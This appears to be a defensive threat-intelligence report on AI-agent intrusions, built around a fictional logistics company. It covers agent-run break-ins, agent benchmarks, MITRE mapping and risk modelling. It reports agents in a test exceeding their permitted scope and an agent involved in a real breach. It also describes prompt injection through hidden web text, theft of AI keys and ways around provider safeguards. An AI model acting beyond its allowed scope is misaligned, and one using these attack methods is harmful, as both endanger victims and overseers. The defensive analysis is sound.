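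There is strong evidence that agents carried out much of the attack, although the attacker set the objectives and made the important decisions. Unit 42's investigators found calls to several models in parallel, files that carried notes from one agent to the next, and scripts that a model had very probably written. The agents also left the victim an 80-page audit of its security. The attacker told Unit 42 about the agents during ransom negotiations, but had reason to exaggerate their role.

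The agents created several ways back in, including login keys, cloud identities and small programs that the cloud runs on demand. If Calder found and removed one, the intruder could return through another.

### Unit 42's study of November 2026

On 24 November, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) added evidence from a group of campaigns. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Unit 42 tracked more than ten of these campaigns between July and September. The targets included government bodies, manufacturers, schools and logistics companies like Calder. In every campaign, the attackers planted a webshell through a flaw in a web application, then handed the intrusion to an agent. A person set the goal, such as reaching the payment system, and the agent collected credentials and moved between machines.

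The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a person was issuing them and 1.4 seconds after the agent took over. One agent, active for 140 minutes across two days, ran about 800 different commands and mapped the victim's cloud, website and databases.

Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands. At the median speed of one command every 1.4 seconds, 8,000 commands take about three hours, so an agent working near that speed would have been idle for most of the 12 days. It may have been waiting for a person to decide what to do next. Defenders could therefore have days to discover such an intruder, even if each burst of activity ends before anyone can react.

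Faisal gives several examples of agents adapting:

- One agent took over a Linux server, then used stolen credentials to enter a Windows server. Within two minutes it began installing webshells there, and over the next 26 minutes it put them in more than 40 places, rotating between five versions.
- Another tried five ways of gaining more rights, one after another. When ready-made exploit programs failed, it built its own copy on the victim's machine.
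- At an American hospitality and gaming company, an agent asked Amazon's cloud for the temporary keys that belong to the server it was running on. The cloud refused the older form of the request, so the agent switched to the newer form and got the keys. It then listed 20 types of cloud service in eight regions and went straight for storage that seemed to hold payment data.

A worm with only the old form of the request would have stopped when the server refused it. But a conventional script could include both forms, and a skilled person would know to try the second. The agent's advantage is that nobody had to prepare for this particular server.

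The agents also left unusual traces. In every campaign they divided their output with section headers, and in more than half they left notes in their scripts explaining what they were doing and why. Unit 42 could only count campaigns it recognised as the work of agents, so its sample might be missing agents that left fewer traces.

These investigations address part of the criticism of Anthropic. Evidence from victims' machines now also supports the claim that people set goals and agents do most of the work. That evidence cannot confirm the 80 to 90% figure or anything else specific to GTG-1002.

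### The spread of attack frameworks

Lateral movement was rare in Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, but the scaffolds that support it are now easy to get. Anthropic notes that PentAGI, which anyone can download, reproduces much of what GTG-1002 had to build. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes intrusions with another open-source framework, Cairn. By the end of October, Google Threat Intelligence Group was advising companies, in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), on defending against intruders who use ARTEX and similar tools.

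People who run intrusions with agents no longer need to be experienced professionals. Anthropic traced GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, to operators probably living in Changsha, two of whom were undergraduates. The group targeted about 50 organisations. A lead agent divided the work among other agents and saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions, so the group could resume an intrusion where it had stopped. Inside a network, the agents listed machines, reused credentials and moved on to the next host. The students were not complete beginners, however. One had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive operations at another.

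### From one token to a whole cloud

An intruder can move between companies through cloud services without accessing any of the companies' own computers. Anthropic investigated several operators it tracks together as GTG-50014. It suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it.

Most of their intrusions began with exposed credentials. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, unpacked them and searched the code for keys that developers had forgotten to remove. A second system collected stolen tokens for GitHub, where companies store their code. Programs tested these keys and tokens and sorted them for use or sale, so an agent already had a valid login when it entered a victim's systems.

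In one case the attackers started with a single developer's token and had full administrative control of the victim's cloud about three hours later. A developer's token may open only a few code repositories, but those can contain credentials for the systems that run the code, and one of those credentials may let the attackers create new administrators. Anthropic doesn't publish the exact route, but it describes the affiliates' usual methods, which include copying all the secrets from a group of servers, turning limited tokens into more powerful ones and interfering with automated software releases.

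Another affiliate broke into an online software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its business customers. The attackers also copied the provider's session store, which held proof that users had already logged in. The copy contained more than 2,100 sets of tokens for Microsoft's sign-in service, from over 40 tenants (each tenant is one organisation's separate area in a shared cloud service). This took about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all of the work.

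A stolen token lets an attacker act as the user without a password until the token expires or someone revokes it. Anthropic reports that the attackers obtained the tokens, but does not report that they used all of them, so Calder's team should not count the 40 tenants as 40 further break-ins. The figure of about 200 customers whose data was stolen is more reliable.

If Calder were one of those customers, its own network might contain no trace of the original break-in. It would have to search its sign-in records for a known user whose session suddenly appeared at an unfamiliar address. Changing passwords might not be enough, since the affiliates often created new keys and sessions that would survive the change.

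### Stolen AI keys and hijacked accounts

Attackers now target AI services and use them to extend their intrusions. A thief can resell a stolen model API key or use it to run agents at the owner's expense, which also makes the agents' activity look like the owner's. When the ShinyHunters affiliates found such keys inside a victim's systems, they switched their attack agents to those keys. According to Anthropic, they used one key for roughly three weeks, and in that time compromised a French retail chain and probed an identity company. A French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software rotated between keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners' traffic.

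The keys come from several sources. Developers leave them in public code, apps and container images (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run). Some attackers used prompt injection to extract keys held by LiteLLM, software that companies run to pass requests to different models. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold what it called cheap access to Claude. It secretly sent customers' requests to another model, while its software stole their Anthropic logins for resale.

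An attacker who controls a cloud account can create a key instead of finding one. *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, from The National CIO Review, recounts a case from Google's September report in which an intruder used a leaked GitHub token to set up AI services and powerful computers in the victim's cloud, then tried to get more graphics processors. Security teams call this LLMjacking. In the ten-hour intrusion that Unit 42 described, the attacker used AI services the victim already had, so the victim paid for part of the attack.

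ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that UNC6508, a China-linked group, ran a local model in compromised cloud environments during a large campaign against American medical facilities. Because the model ran locally, no model provider could have spotted this, but the victims could still find an unexpected workload and perhaps a larger cloud bill.

An intruder can also move through a company's network by taking control of its agent. The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (2026) warns that agents can combine credentials and tools to reach systems beyond their direct permissions. Suppose Calder's agent can't read payroll records but can edit a script that runs each night on another system, which can read them. An intruder who controls the agent can change the script to send them the records on its next run. The agent's list of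 permissions wouldn't reveal this route. To find it, Calder would have to trace what each of the agent's tools can change and which identities act on the result.

The intruder in this example never needs a payroll password, and the payroll system records only the usual nightly access. The unusual event, the edit to the script, appears in the agent's tool-call log.

### Simulated intrusions

Controlled tests let researchers see every step of an attack, which victims and model providers rarely can. The most widely cited is The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, that include stealing credentials, lateral movement and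 reverse engineering. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Completed in 1 of 10 attempts; reached step 17 on average |
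| The Last Ones, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Reached step 11 on average |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Completed in every finished run |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Completed in no attempt |

The May results come from UK AISI, and the July results come from a joint test with its American counterpart, CAISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best closed models completed 6 and 7 out of 10 attempts and averaged 28.5 steps. With so few attempts, the difference between 6 and 7 is not meaningful.

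Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. If an agent had the same chance *p* of completing each step, its chance of completing all 32 would be

*p*^32

A success rate of 1 in 10 corresponds to a *p* of about 93%, and 7 in 10 to about 99%. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can retry them, so the formula is only a rough guide. It predicts averages of about 12 and 27 steps before the first failure, compared with the measured 17 and 28.5. The gap for Kimi K3 suggests that it handled the early steps reliably and got stuck at a few hard ones. The formula also implies that a defender who halves an intruder's chance at one unavoidable step halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Few steps in a real network are unavoidable, though. In the ten-hour intrusion, the protected files blocked one route and the agents continued by other routes.

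The Last Ones has vulnerabilities that its designers planted, and it has no defenders or security tools. An agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. It could complete the exercise by trying thousands of passwords, which would get it locked out elsewhere. The result therefore doesn't extend to companies with a security team on duty.

The newest test removes some of these advantages. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security controls and no planted route. Both models found their own way in without human help, so it is no longer safe to assume that agents need a planted route. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so an attacker using the public versions would first have to get around them.

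Attackers can avoid a provider's safeguards by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. Attackers can also afford many failures. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

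Unit 42 built an attacking system, Zealot, to test agents in Google's cloud. daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack* describes three agents, which specialised in mapping systems, attacking applications and exploiting the cloud. After a single instruction in plain language, they went from first access to sensitive data in two to three minutes. The real intrusions by GTG-50014 and the ransomware attacker took hours. The staged attack shows how quickly agents can follow an existing route, but not how often they would find one in a company that watches its accounts and limits what each can do.

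Agents sometimes go outside the limits of a test. OpenAI reports that in an evaluation that began on 25 July, the institute told agents to attack three simulated environments and listed several systems as off limits. The institute identified 19 events in which agents exceeded the permitted scope, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. An OpenAI agent was also involved in the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so an intrusion may have no hostile operator behind it.

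### Traces by stage

Calder's developers may use coding agents that also run commands in quick bursts and write explanatory notes, so the team should record what its own agents normally do before treating any of the following as suspicious.

| Stage | Trace of an agent | Where to look | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A dense burst of varied commands soon after a new webshell appears | Web server and command logs | An administrator's script; a human intruder with prepared tools |
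| Discovery | One account listing many cloud services in many regions within minutes | Cloud audit log | Inventory or monitoring software |
| Obtaining credentials | One identity searching many code repositories; a server requesting its own cloud keys in two different ways | Repository and cloud logs | The company's own search for exposed secrets; a software update |
| Gaining more rights | Several unrelated methods in quick succession; an exploit built on the server itself | Command and process logs | An authorised security test |
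| Lateral movement | Rapid switches between refused and accepted logins; one credential tried on many systems in parallel | Sign-in records | An automatic job with an outdated password |
| Keeping access | New login keys, cloud identities and automatic tasks created close together; similar webshells in many folders | Cloud audit log; file records | A large software release |
| Using AI services | Model calls from an identity that has never made them; new graphics processors; an unexplained bill | Model usage logs and invoices | A new project that nobody announced |
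| Using the company's agent | The agent edits a script or setting that another system runs with greater rights | Tool-call log | Maintenance that an employee requested |
| Stealing data | A new account reads a table of users, then exports it in bulk | Database log | A backup or a move to a new system |
| Any stage | Section headers, reasoning notes and progress files left among the commands | Recovered scripts and files | An employee's coding agent |

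## Mapping observed behaviour to the MITRE frameworks

To compare reports from different companies, Calder Freight's team files each observed action under an entry in MITRE's ATT&CK or ATLAS catalogue. Security teams call this mapping.

### From a report to a list of actions

In a fictional incident, an AI support agent at a company called Calder receives an email about a late parcel, with a link to what looks like a carrier's tracking page. Hidden text on the page makes the agent send out the password it uses on the company's shipment server. Within the hour, someone logs in with that password. Calder hires an investigator, who writes that an autonomous AI attacker hijacked the agent, stole its password, moved laterally to the shipment server and exfiltrated the customer database.

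The team first breaks the investigator's sentence into actions. An action is one thing that a person or program did to one system at a particular time and that a log could record. "Hijacked the agent and stole its password" becomes three actions: the agent read hidden instructions on a page, read its own settings, and submitted a web form containing the password.

The investigator's conclusions go in a separate column. "Autonomous" and "AI" belong there, because Calder's logs can't show who or what chose the commands. "Exfiltrated the customer database" is also partly a conclusion. The intruder compressed the customer table and the server then sent 2 GB to an unknown address, so the investigator is probably right, but nobody has seen what the upload contained.

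The separation matters most for actions that are often innocent. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre, calls an ATT&CK technique ambiguous if its observable traces aren't enough to show whether the intent was malicious. Listing the accounts on a server is ambiguous because administrators do it all the time. It looks hostile at Calder only because a stranger had logged in a minute earlier, so the team should record that login as the reason for its judgement.

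### Assigning techniques

For each action, the team identifies the tactic by asking what the attacker was trying to achieve, then looks for a technique whose description fits. It uses ATLAS for actions on or through the agent, and ATT&CK for actions on servers, accounts and networks. If the evidence supports a tactic but no particular technique, the team records only the tactic.

| Time | Action | Evidence | Catalogue entry |
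|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Hidden text on the page gave the agent instructions | Saved copy of the page | ATLAS: LLM Prompt Injection |
| 10:02 | The agent read the password in its own settings | Tool-call log | ATLAS: Credentials from AI Agent Configuration |
| 10:03 | The agent submitted the password through a web form | Tool-call log, including the form's contents | ATLAS: Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
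| 10:41 | Someone logged in to the shipment server with that password from an unfamiliar address | Sign-in log | ATT&CK: Valid Accounts |
| 10:42 | The intruder listed the server's accounts | Command log | ATT&CK: Account Discovery |
| 10:46 | The intruder logged in from there to the backup server | Sign-in logs of both servers | ATT&CK: Remote Services: SSH |
| 10:52 | The intruder compressed the customer table | Command log | ATT&CK: Archive Collected Data |
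| 10:58 | The shipment server sent 2 GB to an unknown address | Firewall log | ATT&CK: Exfiltration tactic, technique unknown |

If a team used only ATT&CK, its record of the incident would start with an unexplained login at 10:41. The team might change the password but leave the agent open to the same trick. With ATLAS alone, the record would end at 10:03 with a leaked password and no known damage.

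The investigator called the 10:41 login lateral movement. MITRE's *Lateral Movement* defines that tactic as entering and controlling remote systems on a network, often by passing through several of them. Calder's intruder came straight from the internet with a valid password, so the team classifies the 10:41 login as initial access and the 10:46 login as the first lateral movement. Another analyst could argue that the hijacked agent was already a foothold inside the company, which would make both logins lateral movement. Either answer is acceptable if the team records its reasoning and applies the same rule to later cases.

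Some of the observed behaviour has no exact match in the frameworks. The email that started the attack resembles phishing, but EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) describes phishing in ATLAS as tricking users, and no person read this email. The team therefore marks it as a partial match. No technique covers the speed of the intruder's commands or the intruder's activity on two servers at once, so the team lists both as unmapped behaviour, with the evidence. Forcing them into the nearest technique would later make two quite different incidents appear to share a method.

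Before deciding that a behaviour has no match, the team should check MITRE's more specialised catalogues. If the attack had ended in a fraudulent refund, the Fight Fraud Framework would have helped. According to the Center, it covers fraud that involves at least one digital method and adds two tactics missing from ATT&CK: positioning (preparing accounts or data for the fraud) and monetization (turning the proceeds into usable money).

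The table lists the actions in order, but it doesn't show that the 10:41 login depended on the leak at 10:03. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe Attack Flow, a tool now in its fourth version that turns incident evidence into connected sequences. Calder could do the same on a whiteboard by drawing an arrow wherever one action made another possible.

### How ATLAS has grown for agents

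Two of the three ATLAS entries in Calder's table date only from autumn 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists them in version 5.0.0, along with entries for poisoning an agent's memory or conversation, changing its configuration and finding out which tools it has. MITRE developed the entries with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and counts 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques in the joint release.

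Later entries cover what an attacker can do after hijacking an agent. MITRE's *AI Agent* describes how an attacker can use the victim's agent for command and control, since agents can often run shell commands and reach the internet. In MITRE's *AI Service API*, the attacker hides commands in the normal traffic of an AI service the victim already uses. Cunningham and Dotter also report more than 20 new case studies and a faster procedure for analysing incidents as they happen.

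ATLAS now covers attackers' use of AI as well as attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Generate Malicious Commands* describes attackers having a model write their commands during an attack, and cites the LAMEHUG malware as an example. ATT&CK has also been adding entries about attackers' use of AI, so a team may find a plausible match for the same behaviour in both frameworks. Calder can record both entries and count the action once.

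Published figures for the size of ATLAS differ. Version 5.0.0 had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 16 tactics and 84 techniques for November 2025. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived copy of MITRE's data, has 101 techniques in May 2026, and EC-Council gives 170 in August. EC-Council's figure most likely includes sub-techniques, so the increase probably doesn't mean that MITRE added 69 techniques in three months. With sub-techniques included, version 5.0.0 had 112.

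Older guides may also leave out lateral movement. MITRE's July 2026 data file lists it as the sixteenth tactic, created on 27 October 2025, after version 5.0.0. The same file dates command and control to April 2024. Teams checking what ATLAS covers should use this file rather than an article about ATLAS.

### Maturity and the machine-readable form

Version 5.0.0 also introduced a field called technique maturity, which records how strong the evidence is that a technique works:

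- Feasible means that someone has shown it to work in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated means that it worked in a security test or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

A single real incident is enough for the highest level, so Calder can't use the field to judge how often attackers use a technique. The level can also differ between a technique and its sub-techniques. In the July 2026 file, MITRE rates acquiring public AI artifacts as realized but its sub-technique, acquiring datasets, only as demonstrated, so a team that looked up just the parent technique would overstate the evidence for the sub-technique.

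Mapping by hand works for a few incidents, but for dozens Calder would want software to search them. MITRE publishes both catalogues in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which *ATT&CK Data & Tools* describes as a language and file format for exchanging threat intelligence. A STIX file lists each technique as a separate object with its identifier, description and links to other objects. ThreatQ, a platform for managing threat intelligence, downloads the ATLAS file and stores each technique as an "attack pattern" with its tactics and references.

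If Calder tags its incidents with the same identifiers, an analyst reading a new report about leaked agent credentials can find every earlier case with that entry in seconds. This depends on accurate tagging, because a carelessly mapped incident will turn up in the wrong searches.

### AI entries in ATT&CK

ATT&CK has had two major releases in 2026. The security company SCYTHE identifies three AI-related additions in version 19, which MITRE released on 28 April: a technique for generating content, another for querying public AI services, and a campaign that SCYTHE calls AI-orchestrated. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists another addition, the use of invisible characters to hide malicious content in text, which could apply to planted instructions.

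Version 20 followed on 13 October. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces new "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The Enterprise part of the catalogue, which covers ordinary corporate systems, grew by a net five techniques and four sub-techniques after April, to 227 and 479. Some of the additions may be unrelated to AI. Analysts therefore still map most of what an attacker's agent does inside a network to entries that MITRE wrote to describe human intruders.

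Version 19 also changed the meaning of older mappings. MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to the April edition of its *Updates* (2026). Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) describes stealth as hiding while the security tools keep running, and defense impairment as disrupting those tools, for instance by switching off logging. Stealth kept Defense Evasion's identifier, TA0005.

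A 2025 record labelled only "TA0005" now appears to describe an intruder who hid, even if the intruder deleted the logs. The July 2026 ATLAS file has the same problem because its Defense Evasion tactic still links to TA0005. Calder should store the catalogue's version number next to every identifier. MITRE's ATT&CK Sync tool helps organisations bring new versions into their systems.

### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

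*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the largest published mapping of AI-assisted attackers. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary and mapped them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in that version.

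An observation is probably one technique used by one account, however many times the account used it. This would explain why the average of 16.7 observations per account is close to the median of 16 distinct techniques. An attacker who had Claude write one piece of malware may therefore count the same as one who had it write fifty.

| Use of Claude | Accounts | Share of 832 |
|---|---|---|
| Any technique for evading defences | about 702 | 84.4% |
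| Developing malware | 560 | 67% |
| Hiding the contents of files or code | about 538 | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | about 465 | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | about 457 | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 54 | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare tools. Few used it to make decisions inside a victim's network, although this became a little more common during the year. Between the first and second halves of the year, observations of account discovery rose by 8.9% and of automated data theft by 6.2%, while observations of attack tool building fell by 12% and of phishing by 8.6%.

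Anthropic also gave every account a risk score out of 100. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. This difference was larger than for any other technique.

Technical skill and the number of techniques, both familiar measures of a dangerous attacker, were of little use. Their correlations with the rest of the score were 0.28 and 0.27, so each would account for only 7 or 8% of the variation between accounts. The choice of product made no measurable difference either, and 80% of the attackers used Claude Code.

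### How ARiES adds up risk

Anthropic's AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) runs from 0 to 100 and combines how threatening the attacker appears, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the impact that investigators observed or thought possible.

Traditional formulas multiply the parts of a risk:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

Multiplying the parts gives zero if any part is zero. That makes sense for predicting losses, because an attack on a flaw that doesn't exist will fail, but it works badly for deciding which accounts to investigate. Guru and colleagues describe a beginner who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Multiplication gives zero risk because the beginner has no malicious intent, even though the exploit exists. Guru and colleagues also describe a malicious user who has finished working malware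 but has no known victim yet. Multiplication would again give zero, although this is when a warning would be most useful.

Suppose, for illustration, that each component is scored from 0 to 10. The beginner scores 0 for threat, 9 for the model's contribution and 8 for possible impact, while an ordinary criminal scores 5 on all three. Multiplying the scores gives the beginner 0 and the criminal 125. Adding them gives the beginner 17 and the criminal 15, so the investigator would look at the beginner first.

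The total doesn't show why an account scored highly. Two accounts with equal totals may need different responses, such as a conversation with a careless student and a call to the police. Guru and colleagues state that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Calder can't use it to estimate how likely an attack on the company is or what the attack would cost, and an account with 60 points isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one with 30. Calder also couldn't calculate the score for its own intruders, because ARiES relies on Anthropic's classifiers and Anthropic's records of account activity.

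### Testing the study's conclusions

Guru and colleagues conclude that more attackers are using AI and that they are becoming more dangerous. Anthropic banned many other accounts during the year and chose these 832 because it had enough detail to map them, so a rising share of high scores among them can't show that the number of attackers using AI grew.

How accounts were selected could also have affected the scores. Accounts that asked only a few vague questions would have left too little to map, so the study probably overrepresents persistent attackers and those whom Anthropic investigated closely. Skill and breadth may have appeared to matter so little partly because the attackers in the sample were too similar. A sample that included less active and less skilled attackers might have shown a stronger link.

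Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise from 33% to 56%. If Anthropic became better at finding serious attackers, their share would rise even if attackers had not changed. Investigators might also have written fuller summaries in the second half, leaving more to score. This is less likely, because fuller summaries should have contained more techniques, and the median stayed at 16.

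The rise may also make the change in behaviour look larger than it was. If many accounts score close to a fixed threshold, a small change in scores can move a large share of them across it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an assumption), an average increase of about six points would be enough to move the share from 33% to 56%. That would still be a real increase, and it would fit the fairly small changes in which techniques attackers used.

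The link between lateral movement and high scores is partly built into the method. Guru and colleagues give lateral movement one of the highest risk weights in their scoring, so an account that moved through a victim's network would score highly almost by definition. They checked for a similar circularity in technical skill and found that removing it hardly changed the ranking, but they report no such check for lateral movement.

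The study also covers only one company's models. An attacker who used Claude to write malware and then switched to an open-weight model inside the network would count only as a malware developer. Others may have moved between machines by hand, or asked Claude for help and been refused. The 54 accounts therefore represent only attackers who used Claude for lateral movement, not all those who moved laterally or all those who used AI to do it.

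The 6.5% figure can't be compared directly with Unit 42's finding that agents moved between machines in every campaign it tracked between July and September, because Unit 42 picked campaigns in which an agent had already taken over an intrusion. The two results describe different groups of attackers, so the difference between 6.5% and 100% isn't a trend. Some of Anthropic's results also appear in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, so that report doesn't independently confirm them.

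Given these limits, the study supports only the conclusion that, over the year, the attackers whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail used Claude somewhat more for work inside victims' networks. Calder can rely on the list of techniques as evidence of what attackers asked for, but should be more careful with the percentages.

### The missing entry for orchestration

GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, received the maximum risk score of 100, but Anthropic found only 30 techniques across 13 tactics in its activity. Dozens of medium-risk attackers had similar counts, and several low-risk attackers used more than 30 techniques.

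Guru and colleagues argue that the group stood out because its agents chained techniques together. All 13,873 observations fitted into ATT&CK, which has entries for scanning a network, stealing a password and logging in to the next machine. But the researchers found no entry for the behaviour they considered most dangerous, an agent that does all three in turn and decides where to go next.

A list of techniques also omits how many times an attacker used each one and how long the attack took. Trying a stolen password on one server can produce the same entry as trying it on a thousand. If human testers had taken two weeks over the steps in Unit 42's ten-hour ransomware case, their list of techniques would have been the same as the agents'.

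The score of 100 is weaker evidence for the importance of orchestration than it appears, because ARiES also gives points for the attacker's threat profile and for impact. GTG-1002 was a state-sponsored group that had broken into government systems, so it would probably have scored highly even if people had typed every command. To isolate the effect of orchestration, Anthropic would need to compare attackers with similar backing and victims, some of whom used agents and some of whom didn't.

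Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing techniques and describe autonomous behaviour, and Anthropic has discussed this with MITRE. Version 20 still has 15 Enterprise tactics, and MITRE's summary of the release doesn't mention a category for orchestration.

There is a good case for leaving orchestration by AI agents out of ATT&CK's list of techniques. ATT&CK describes what an attacker does to a victim's systems, and a login with a stolen password leaves much the same record whether a person or an agent chose to make it. Victims can rarely tell which it was. If MITRE gave orchestration a technique number, analysts would be tempted to assign it whenever an attack seemed fast. They would then be recording a guess about the attacker as an observed action.

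### Autonomy, tempo and parallelism

Calder can record the missing information without waiting for MITRE by adding three fields to each incident, not to the individual techniques, which stay unchanged.

| Field | What to record | Calder's incident |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Who chose the target and approved each major step (a person, an agent or unknown), with the evidence | Unknown |
| Tempo | The median gap between commands, and the longest pause | 1.5 seconds; 38 minutes |
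| Parallelism | The largest number of machines or accounts in use within the same minute | Two servers, from 10:46 |

Describing tempo takes two numbers, the 38-minute pause between the leak and the login and the median gap of 1.5 seconds between commands, because a single average would hide the pattern. If the intruder ran 200 commands by 10:58, the average over the 55 minutes since the password leaked would be one command every 16.5 seconds, not far from the pace that Unit 42 measured for people. The median gap is close to the pace it measured for agents. The pause is also how long Calder had to notice the leak and change the password before the intruder logged in.

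A conventional script can work as fast as an agent and run as many tasks at once, so the team should also read the commands in order and check whether they change according to what the intruder found on each server. Even if they do, the team should record "probably an agent" in the column for conclusions.

Autonomy is the hardest field for a victim to fill in. During the 38-minute pause, a person may have read the stolen password and decided to use it, or a program may have checked for new passwords once an hour. If the attacker used a model provider, that provider might know which happened, so Calder should mark the field "unknown" and return to it if the provider publishes anything about the case. GTG-1002's entry would be much fuller, because Anthropic could see which decisions people had made.

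## Putting threat intelligence into a risk model for agents

A mapped report describes an attack on someone else. Before paying for a defence, Calder Freight uses its risk model to estimate what the same attack could do to its own agents. This example covers Calder's support agent, which reads incoming mail, looks up customer records and sends email. The agent can also issue refunds, but the example leaves that out. All of Calder's figures are invented.

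### The agent inventory

The team first lists every agent and answers five questions about each.

| Question | Support agent |
|---|---|
| What does it read? | Incoming email and attachments; customer records |
| Which tools does it have? | Record lookup; outgoing email |
| Which credentials does it hold? | A mailbox token; a database login that can read every customer's record |
| Who can write to its inputs? | Anyone with an email address; customers, who type their own delivery notes; Calder's staff |
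| What is it built from? | The model, the scaffold and every software package, with versions |

The delivery notes are easy to miss. They sit in Calder's own database and look like internal data, but customers wrote them.

The inventory already shows that Calder's agent is risky. It has access to private data and untrusted content, and it can communicate externally. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the researcher Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". One injected prompt can make an agent with all three properties steal data. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent any two of the three without human approval, but Calder's agent has all three and nobody approves its messages.

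An agent missing from the list gets no risk estimate. When OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes security guidance, released its list of the main risks for agentic applications, co-lead Keren Katz warned that companies were already exposed to attacks, "often without realizing that agents are running in their environments" (OWASP, 2025). Help Net Security cites IBM data showing that only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting AI tools that staff use without approval, and some of those policies may not work. Calder could look for unlisted agents in model providers' invoices, apps that staff have connected to their work accounts, and network traffic to AI services.

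The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of trusted agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it. Denying access also helps complete the registry, because the owner of an unlisted agent will soon ask why it stopped working.

The list of components matters most during a supply-chain attack. In March 2026, backdoored versions of LiteLLM, which passes requests to different models, were online for three hours, and people downloaded them nearly 47,000 times. A company with no list could easily spend more than three hours finding out whether it uses LiteLLM.

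### Attack paths

An attack path starts at an input that an outsider can write to and ends in a harm. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) works through a case very like Calder's. A developer uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to answer customers' email, and the agent can query the customer database. A malicious customer wants other customers' records.

The researchers put the harm at the top of a tree and split it into two objectives, manipulating the model and getting the data out. Under each objective they listed techniques, and under each technique the ways to carry it out in that system. The attacker needs only one way to reach each objective, so an objective is as likely as its easiest route. The attacker must achieve both objectives, so the researchers rated the attack as likely as the harder one.

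With OpenClaw's default settings, the risk was 9, the top of the scale. Running the agent's shell in a sandbox without network access left it at 9, because the email tool ran outside the sandbox and the developer's chat app automatically fetched images, whose addresses could carry stolen data. The risk fell to 3 only with two further controls, a list of permitted email recipients and a filter that removed image addresses from the agent's replies. The likelihood of a successful injection stayed high throughout, because a support agent has to read customers' mail.

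These scores are expert judgements, not measurements, and Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. The list of permitted recipients would also have to be narrow, because a support agent must be able to reply to customers, and the attacker is one of them.

Calder's team draws four paths, then attaches the techniques it has mapped from reports and notes how strong the evidence is.

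| Path | Techniques | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden text in an email makes the agent look up other customers' records and email them out | LLM Prompt Injection; Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Criminals stole an AI vendor's keys through injection; researchers have demonstrated the email version |
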